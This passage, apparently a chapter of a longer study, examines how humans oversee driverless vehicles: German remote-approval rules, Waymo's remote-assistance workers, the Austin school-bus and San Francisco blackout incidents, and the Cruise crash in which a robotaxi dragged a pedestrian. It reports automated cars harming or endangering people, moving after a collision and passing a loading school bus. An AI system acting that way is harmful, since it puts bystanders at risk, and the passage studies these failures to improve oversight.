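Neither the Act's definition of the Technical Supervision nor the ordinance limits how many vehicles one person may oversee. Since the vehicles must be able to operate without constant monitoring, one engineer can oversee many of them, and the companies' business case probably depends on this.

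The limit comes from how often the vehicles ask. As an invented example, suppose that each vehicle needs an approval once every five hours, and each takes three minutes on average, including the investigation and the record. Fifty vehicles produce ten requests an hour, or 30 minutes of work. If $s$ is the average time per request and $\rho$ is the share of the hour that the work takes up, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the engineer turns to a new request:

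$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s.$$

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. The wait is 3 minutes with 50 vehicles ($\rho$ = 0.5) and 27 minutes with 90 ($\rho$ = 0.9), and the shuttle stands in the street with its hazard lights on until the engineer responds. At 100 vehicles the engineer can no longer keep up. Real waits would be longer because requests tend to come together, for example when a burst pipe closes a street that a dozen shuttles use.

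Fleet operators would solve this by employing more people. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom asks lawmakers to let a legal person, such as a company, serve as the Technical Supervision, with clearly assigned roles inside it. Bitkom argues that this would help fleets grow. It would also fit the way control rooms work, since no single engineer can be on duty around the clock. But nobody would have to be personally answerable as the Technical Supervision, and personal accountability is one of the main reasons for asking a human at all. A compromise would be to make the company responsible for staffing and training, but still record the name of the person who approved each manoeuvre.

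### Few vehicles and supervisors on the spot

By late May 2026, no driverless system was in use in Germany on a significant scale, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Many cities were running trials in public transport, and some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis during the year. European approval covered only small series of up to 1,500 such vehicles a year.

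The trials reveal little about remote approval because the ordinance requires a Technical Supervision to be on site and monitor the driverless vehicle permanently. That person can see the vehicle directly, supervises only one and can respond immediately. A remote engineer supervising 50 vehicles has none of these advantages. However, a trial operator must plan to supply the authorities with data on how many manoeuvres humans released and for how long. These data could at least show how often a vehicle that follows traffic law needs human approval on German streets.

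### A vehicle that weighs the reasons itself

The opposite design lets the vehicle decide when to break a traffic rule. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that monitors the vehicle's behaviour on behalf of several *stakeholders*, the people with an interest in how it drives. The program builds on one part of meaningful human control, the requirement that a system respond to relevant human reasons. No human takes part while the vehicle is driving.

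The program gives each stakeholder a score between 0 (completely dissatisfied) and 1 (fully satisfied). In the researchers' example, a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road and has to enter the oncoming lane to overtake.

| Stakeholder | Interest | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Compliance with traffic rules | Crossing the centre line |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | A car within 8 metres, especially for more than 5 seconds |
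| Driver | Getting there quickly | More than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |

Beyond these limits, the scores fall exponentially. For a car that has spent $t$ seconds close behind the cyclist, with $t$ above 10, and for one that is $x$ metres over the centre line, the scores are

$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2(t-10)}, \qquad R_{\text{policymaker}} = e^{-0.2x}.$$

If any score falls below 0.7, the program triggers a search for a new path by the car's route planner. The planner normally treats the oncoming lane almost like an obstacle, but during this search it can temporarily reduce the penalty for using that lane.

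Suryana and colleagues simulated the drive with and without the program. Without it, the car stopped and started behind the cyclist all the way and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, while the driver's fell to zero. With the program, the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the oncoming lane, overtook, returned to its own lane and arrived after 18 seconds. The scores of the cyclist and the policymaker dropped during the manoeuvre and then recovered.

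The car saved 17 seconds, but little of that was due to the scoring. The car without the program could not get permission to cross the line, so it was bound to be slower. A rule to overtake after about 12 seconds if the road is clear would probably have produced much the same drive. The simulation also covers only one scenario with one cyclist.

The formulas contain moral judgements as well. Both use the same factor of 0.2, so a metre over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score as much as each second of waiting beyond the tenth lowers the driver's. The policymaker's score doesn't fall below 0.7 until the car is almost 1.8 metres over the line. It doesn't depend on whether the line is solid or was painted there because of a blind bend. No official chose these values. The researchers based the distances and waiting times on studies of cyclists and drivers, but the threshold of 0.7 is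 a setting that a manufacturer could change.

The program detects when somebody's reasons are getting too little weight, but it doesn't decide whose reasons should prevail, which the researchers leave to future work. They also acknowledge that the threshold doesn't capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or visibility on a hilly road. The program does provide an explanation, because its scores show afterwards which stakeholder's interest led the car to change its plan, in this case the driver's impatience.

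### What the human's approval adds

In the van example, a car that used the driver's score would start looking for a way across the line after about 12 seconds, while the shuttle took well over two minutes. The people behind the shuttle are delayed too, and they might include an ambulance crew.

The best argument for the German procedure is that a trained person looks at the particular case and has to answer for the decision. A solid line often marks a place where overtaking is dangerous, and that person may know why it is there. A badly chosen setting could also have a much wider effect than one driver's habit of crossing the line, because it could send every vehicle in a fleet across it.

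On the other hand, the approval may become a formality. If nearly every request concerns a parked van and an empty lane, the engineer will nearly always be right to approve it, and after a few hundred such requests may approve a dangerous one too. The same worry applies to Claude Code's permission prompts, nearly all of which users approve. An engineer who could lose a licence will probably be more careful than those users, but the task is just as monotonous.

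Under the cost rule for software assistants, many of these requests would not be worth the delay. When the vehicle moves at walking pace and can see the whole stretch, the human can prevent little harm, because the vehicle must already check for danger and refuse if it finds any. Lawmakers could approve this class of manoeuvre in advance and leave the Technical Supervision to deal with unsettled cases, such as a traffic light stuck on red or a detour over the pavement around a fire. The main risk is that the vehicle would have to judge for itself whether its view is clear, and it may not recognise a blind bend. The exemption could therefore start with streets that the authority has inspected, since it already examines each operating area before approving it.

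## Robotaxis that ask a remote worker

A German statute specifies when a driverless vehicle must request human input, who may respond, and what the response can authorize. American robotaxis also send questions to remote workers, but no federal standard covers those workers or their answers, so each company writes its own rules. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies to explain theirs. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their workers step in.

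### About 70 workers for 3,000 cars

Remote workers mostly give advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's remote workers, who support its driverless trucks, to dispatchers who pass information to human drivers. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company's workers wait in a pool for questions rather than follow a vehicle through its journey. A car sends a question when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". The question goes to a free worker whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.

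The worker sees live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional map of what its sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, which cites a company blog post. Some questions are about whether the cabin is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. Answering takes a few seconds on average, and the worker then returns to the pool. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

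A senior team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, police officers and tow trucks. Remote workers can also call 911. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that one did so after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The workers only answer questions and don't have to watch the cars, so whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars send questions, which Waymo treats as a trade secret. The company also argues that the raw number of questions reveals little about how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point, but it doesn't apply to the share of answers that changed what a car did or the share that were wrong. The share of wrong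 answers is $e_h$, the human's error rate, in the cost rule for software assistants, and no outsider knows it.

Waymo probably has a good estimate, because it measures its workers on correctness and handling time. A worker who makes a mistake immediately loses the certificate and must retrain before answering live questions again. Correctness and handling time can conflict, since the easiest way to answer faster is to spend less time looking at each scene.

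### Advice and control

Every company told Markey that the vehicle makes the final decision. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path, much as the German shuttle stayed behind the van. The companies differ in what a worker can do when advice isn't enough. The table combines the letters with figures that Markey's office obtained later.

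| Company | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? | One-way delay of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, though a special team can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | Median of 150 milliseconds to US centres and 250 to centres abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, and 500 at worst |
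| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

By February 2026 Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's remote workers have more control. They can change the car's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards, and drive it if nothing else works. The car has to be almost stationary when they take over, and its software limits the speed. In its letter, Tesla justifies remote driving by the need to move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

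Remote driving is more sensitive to delay than answering a car's question. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time, which may be acceptable on an empty street but not beside a stretcher. Remote driving also creates controls that an attacker could take over. Aurora says nobody inside or outside the company can steer its trucks remotely, because it didn't build that function.

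When a remote worker only advises the car, these fractions of a second matter less than Markey's report suggests. If the car has already stopped to ask a question, the 250 milliseconds a signal takes to cross the Pacific barely matter. Long waits happen because it takes time to find a free worker and for that worker to understand the scene, and the figures in the table include neither delay.

The default action when no one answers therefore matters more than the speed of the connection. An Aurora truck that gets no response makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo designed its cars to find a safe place to pull over if they lose a stable connection. But a car with a good connection can still get no answer if all the remote workers are busy.

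### A school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a remote worker gave a robotaxi the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped.

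An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then drove past it in the next lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, on the Waymo's side of the road. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and then the car behind it drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and there was no crash.

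The car had already done the right thing by stopping before it asked the remote worker. It had no passenger to delay, and waiting for the bus to fold in its stop arms would have delayed the traffic behind by perhaps a minute. Asking could save that minute if the bus's signals were off, but it could endanger a child if they were on and the worker got it wrong. The reason to ask gets stronger as the car waits, since the bus may have broken down, so a rule could have the car wait two or three minutes before it asks.

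Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject a worker's suggestion, and Zoox had told him that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt such assurances. The NTSB has not yet explained why the Waymo accepted the answer, but the type of question probably mattered. Although a car can check a suggested path against its sensors and refuse if a cyclist is in the way, it can't easily check an answer when it asked the question because its sensor data was ambiguous. The car's action was also dangerous even without an imminent collision to detect, because a child might have stepped out. The law makes everyone stop so that nobody has to predict whether a child will.

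For this kind of question, giving advice is almost the same as controlling the car. The worker in Novi never steered, but the worker's one-word answer seems to have determined whether the car moved. The audit that Waymo commissioned in 2025 from TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, examined training and whether the workers' activities counted as assistance or driving. A programme can pass that audit even if a worker's mistake could still send a car past a school bus.

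A safer rule would treat the worker's answer as evidence and combine it with what the car already knows. As an invented example, suppose the car puts the probability that the signals are on at 80%, and that workers get such questions right 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is still

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17.$$

A 17% chance of passing a loading school bus is far too high when the alternative is a short wait. The car could ask a second worker, and a second "No" would reduce the probability to about 1% if the two workers' errors were unrelated. But both workers would see the same images, so sun glare on the lens could mislead both.

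It is also unclear why the worker said "No". Markey's office asks whether this person held a US driving licence and whether the images arrived late. Waymo's workers in the Philippines need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan, so the licence is an unlikely explanation. A brief delay is also unlikely, since the stop arms were out both before and after the answer. The wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. Four drivers had also just ignored the bus, which could have made the signals look inactive.

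The NTSB's findings were still preliminary in September 2026. When the agency opened the investigation in January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo had supposedly fixed its school bus problem two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a media report about one of the company's cars. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, then documented 19 violations. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether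 Waymo had done so. The company had not, and CBS News reports that it refused the district's request.

On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A robotaxi recall can be a software update that needs no garage visit, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that all the cars had the new software by 17 November, before the filing. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the fault was in software released from 20 August. It could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it, which is also what happened on East Oltorf Street.

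The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company was confident that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, refers to rough calculations that put Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter in Austin, but Peña gave only a national figure of "thousands" of encounters a week.

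Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, also asks when a company should take its cars off the road. A human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and he suggests a similar points system for automated drivers, which would be a decision rule for the whole fleet. Waymo could also have kept its cars away from buses that can be tracked online, or put safety drivers in the cars. Either option would have cost far less than closing the service.

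In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the fault, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The faulty software had been on the road for only about three months before the update, and the later period was much longer, so this doesn't show that the update made things worse. But an effective fix should have left few incidents. Bot Mutiny, a little-known blog that read the regulator's filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. If so, a later change may have worked. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

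### When every car asks at once

On the evening of 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars could do this without help, and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they occasionally asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution". With so many signals dark, a backlog of requests formed, and cars stood in the street until a worker answered.

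*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some other accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and that first responders moved two more. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

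City staff could not get through to Waymo either. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's line for first responders. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department says dispatchers called the line 31 times. Two or three people assigned only to this line could probably have handled that many calls in an evening, along with calls from other agencies. The surge in questions from Waymo's cars had left cars in the firefighters' way, and Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge had also delayed answers on this line.

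On a normal day, a shared pool of workers is efficient because cars run into trouble at unrelated moments. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 workers, and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. The workers can then answer 40 questions a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 17 questions arrive in an average minute. That number would typically vary by about four, so the workers almost never fall behind.

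In a blackout the cars' troubles are no longer unrelated. They all run the same software, and they all meet dark signals at the same time. Suppose each car now asks once for every ten minutes it spends driving. That produces 100 questions a minute at first, and the queue grows by 60 a minute. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new questions. With 40 answers a minute for 1,000 cars, each car eventually gets one answer every 25 minutes, of which it spends ten driving and 15 standing still. In general, if workers can give $C$ answers a minute to $N$ cars, and a car can drive for $T$ minutes between questions, the share of cars standing still is

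$$1 - \frac{CT}{N}$$

whenever the cars ask more than the workers can answer. Here it is 60%, or 600 cars. Doubling the number of workers would cut this to 200 cars, and so would halving the number of questions. A company can't easily double its trained staff in the first ten minutes of a blackout, but it can change in advance what its cars ask about.

Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, found it hard to accept that San Francisco should rely on workers in the Philippines in an emergency. A Waymo manager replied that their location had made no difference, which is plausible because a quarter-second delay on the data link is negligible beside a wait of two minutes or more. Mahmood's doubts about the number of workers are harder to dismiss. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many it had added or when its capacity would increase. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand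 to 20,000 cars. At the February 2026 ratio of workers to cars, that would require about 470 workers on duty, though Waymo says its cars need less help per mile each year.

Koopman, in comments reported by Fortune (2025), called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars followed their rule, but it didn't account for the delay caused by asking, which had risen during the blackout from a few seconds to several minutes of blocked road. In the cost rule, $c$ had increased while the benefit of asking stayed about the same, so the cars should have asked less, even though their surroundings gave them more reason to ask. Under a better rule, each car would receive an estimate of the current wait. If the wait were longer than, say, 30 seconds, a car confident enough to treat the signal as a four-way stop would do so, and any other car would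 pull over out of traffic.

After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also told the hearing that it had created a way to prioritize urgent problems. If workers handled requests in order of arrival, a car stopped in front of a fire engine could wait behind one at an empty junction. Stanford CIS adds that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if workers deal with each car separately.

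According to its letter, Zoox also monitors how busy its remote workers are and can take robotaxis out of service when there are too few workers. Waymo eventually paused its service in the affected area and told its cars to pull over, but many were already stuck. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows that remote operations need regulation. A regulator could require a company to show that its workers can cope when every car in a city needs help, or that the cars can clear the road without them.

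### When an authority needs to reach the car

Sometimes the human needs something from the car, as when it is in a fire crew's way. This problem predates the blackout. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists about 50 written reports in which the fire department described driverless cars interfering with its work during roughly the first seven months of that year. Some cars had blocked fire stations, and others had driven into the middle of an operation.

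The car that blocked an ambulance on its way to the mass shooting in Austin in March 2026 had stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn. In a bystander video described by Axios, a police officer arrives after about 30 seconds and scans a code on the car with his phone to reach Waymo's specialists. He can get in after another 30 seconds, and he takes almost a minute more to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

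This was much better than 53 minutes on hold, and the procedure worked as Waymo's training guide describes. But it took up a police officer's time during a mass shooting, and early in the video only bystanders were there, shouting at the car. Waymo's 2 mph tool wouldn't have helped, because the company reserves it for moving stopped cars onto the shoulder of a fast road. A Tesla worker could in principle have driven the car out of the way from an office. This is the best argument for remote driving at low speed, although someone would still have had to notice the ambulance and judge which way to go in a crowd.

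California's legislature had already passed a law on this in 2024, AB 1777, which required companies to staff a phone line by 1 July 2026 so that first responders could reach a human within 30 seconds. The law also covers *geofences* around emergencies, which are virtual boundaries meant to keep driverless cars out. At the March hearing, San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect their own "avoid the area" notices to its software, but the company wouldn't commit to it there.

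The 30-second limit is a good rule because anyone can measure it, and it forces companies to keep enough staff on the phone line even when their cars are sending remote workers many questions. But it limits only how long callers wait for an answer. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, told the hearing that remote workers sometimes can't move the car even after firefighters get through to them, so the crew has to move it. A second limit, on the time until the road is clear, would cover the delay that matters to an ambulance crew. Geofences avoid the phone call altogether, but someone has to draw them, and dispatchers may have more urgent things to do in the first minutes of a shooting.

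Texas followed in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets. The state could then withdraw a company's licence, an option it lacked when Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stop.

In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers and operators of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones (Stumpf, *'Public Trust Is Earned'*). Morrison called this unacceptable and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions. He planned to meet the developers by the end of the year and said NHTSA would use its enforcement powers if they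 didn't solve the problem. Companies had until the end of July to propose solutions, and the agency set out no specific penalties (dpa-AFX, *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response*, 2026).

In the letter, Morrison expects the car itself to recognise an emergency and keep clear, which goes further than California's phone line. Firefighters wouldn't have to call or depend on a remote worker being free, but this is harder to achieve. Koopman told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and he thinks machine learning does worst in those situations. Until cars improve at this, police officers and firefighters will need a person at the company who answers quickly and can get the car moved.

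## After a collision: stay, move or call for help

Police officers and firefighters usually want a stopped robotaxi out of their way, but after a collision, moving the car can do more harm than leaving it in the road, because someone may be underneath. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged an injured woman about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over.

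Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car had behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two timelines and addresses the safety engineering questions that both firms left out.

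### The first nine seconds

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

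| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connected to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds made the software begin to stop the car |
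| 8.8 | The car came to rest with her still underneath |

Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

Exponent doubted that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her, and thought a human driver probably could not have. It calculated that the car had to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane, but the car braked 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman thinks the car had earlier warnings. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predictions had put them on a possible collision course, but the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way.

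### A rule meant to clear the road

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. After this impact, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Instead, it recorded a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car although she was in front of it.

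The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the rule for side impacts should have kept it there. But the map in its software had the edge of that lane wrong, so the car started moving to reach the outermost lane.

Better sensors and a better map would not have fixed Cruise's rule for side impacts. Exponent also found that, when choosing a response to a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. So the car did what its designers intended after a side impact with someone who might be badly hurt. That rule would have been dangerous even if the software had judged the impact correctly, because a person struck by the side of a car can fall under its rear wheels.

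The rule was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed it under pressure from critics after its robotaxis repeatedly stalled and blocked streets. The car had been stationary for a twentieth of a second when it drove off to find a better place to stop. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if the woman's body had not interfered with its wheels.

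Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 200 collisions with a pedestrian leaves someone under the car, and that waiting for help blocks a lane for ten minutes. Over 200 collisions, waiting would block a lane for about 33 hours in total, while pulling over at once would drag one person along the road. A blocked lane can delay an ambulance, but any ambulance on its way is most likely coming to this crash.

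### What asking first would have required

The remote workers connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging entirely. That is probably right, but only if the workers had understood what they were seeing.

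Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's internal investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one worker saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and another saw the car already pulling over. Yet Cruise's incident team in San Francisco at first rated the crash as minor, based on what it had heard from remote assistance. The first video the car sent lasted three seconds and showed only the impact. A 14-second video followed about three minutes after the crash, but it didn't show the dragging either.

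A worker looking at those images and asked "may I pull over?" might well have said yes. A better question is "where is the person I hit?", because a worker who can't see her has to say so. The car should respond to "I don't know" or to no reply as it would to "under the car", and stay still until a remote worker or somebody at the scene has located everyone involved. Friday, the office assistant, needed a time limit because a room full of colleagues was waiting, but the car shouldn't have one, because waiting longer for a reply doesn't make it safer to move. A fire might justify moving without an answer, but holding up traffic doesn't.

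People next to the car may have the best view of the scene. About eight minutes after the crash, emergency responders used the robotaxi's voice link to tell the remote workers to keep it where it was. A bystander had called 911 about two minutes after the impact. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors ever called, and recommends that remote workers call 911 at once if they have any reason to think someone may be hurt. They can call while the car waits, before anyone decides whether it may move.

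### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted in Cruise's crisis channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew by the time the company briefed government officials that day. Senior managers were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Those stories were wrong, but Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

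Before meeting with NHTSA, Cruise's staff discussed the dragging, which one of Cruise's senior lawyers considered the biggest issue. They planned to play the full 45-second video and answer questions. The engineer's internet connection kept failing, the officials did not see the whole video, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

Cruise also had to file a written report with NHTSA within a day, including "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted it, and Cruise submitted it without mentioning the car's second movement. Cruise repeated this account in its ten-day report and said there were no updates. Only the 30-day report, which Cruise's chief legal officer reviewed at General Motors' urging, included the dragging.

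California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had permitted Cruise to operate without drivers, said the company had not told it about the dragging either. The California Public Utilities Commission also accused Cruise of withholding details and ordered it to answer for misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
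| CPUC | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, and closer oversight for at least two years |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000, and a three-year agreement with conditions |

The CPUC's ruling fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the commission lacked the full details. Cruise had first offered $75,000. According to Claims Journal (2024), the final amount was the maximum that the commission could impose. Cruise's fines total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million it paid the injured woman in a settlement, according to SFist (2024). Losing its permits probably hurt the company more than the fines or the settlement. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

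Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise paid for, found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case as long as Cruise keeps to the agreement, which also requires a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

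Whatever the managers intended, playing a video and waiting for questions was a poor way to report a crash. It left the officials to discover the most important fact themselves, on a screen that kept going blank. A rule for such reports should require the company to state in words whether anyone was hurt, where any injured person ended up and whether the vehicle moved after the impact, and to correct the report when it learns more. NHTSA says it discovered the omissions by watching the video it had requested, so the video was useful as a check on the written account.

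### A child who could walk away

A Waymo acted more cautiously after a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., a nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near her school and crossed the road quickly between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo, which had no passengers, was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb.

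The car stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb beyond the crash site, where it waited for the police. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

Things happened in the right order: the car stopped, a human called for help, and the car moved only when a human told it to. The car did eventually clear the road, which was a school street during the morning drop-off, so a car that stops first doesn't have to block traffic until the police have finished.

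But the San Francisco crash was a harder test of a company's rule than the Santa Monica one. The child in Santa Monica could walk away, and once she was on the kerb, anyone looking through the car's cameras could have seen that she was not underneath it. The woman in San Francisco lay out of sight of most of the car's sensors, and the software had misjudged the impact. Waymo's rule might have protected her too, since a stationary car would not have dragged her, but the remote worker would then have found it much harder to decide whether to move the car. The preliminary findings don't include how long the car waited in Santa Monica or what the worker checked before moving it. NHTSA is investigating the response after the impact as well as the car's speed and caution near the school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student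 collision near elementary school*.

### The duty to stop when nobody is driving

Human drivers have had legal duties after a crash for about as long as there have been cars. Section 20001 of California's Vehicle Code requires a driver involved in an accident that injures someone else to "immediately stop the vehicle at the scene of the accident". The driver must also give their name and address, notify the police and provide reasonable help, which can include arranging transport to a doctor. San Francisco police cited the Nissan's driver under section 20001.

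When a crash damages only property, section 20002 instead requires the driver to stop at the nearest place that won't impede traffic or endanger other motorists. California law therefore already bases the choice between staying and clearing the road on whether anyone is hurt, whereas Cruise's software based it on which side of the car had been hit.

A driverless car can stop by itself and display or transmit the details of its owner and insurer, but it can't carry out all of these duties. It can't put pressure on a wound, or notice that a man who insists he is fine can't remember his own name. A remote worker can call an ambulance and talk to the injured person through the car's speakers, but physical help must wait for a passenger, a bystander or a paramedic.

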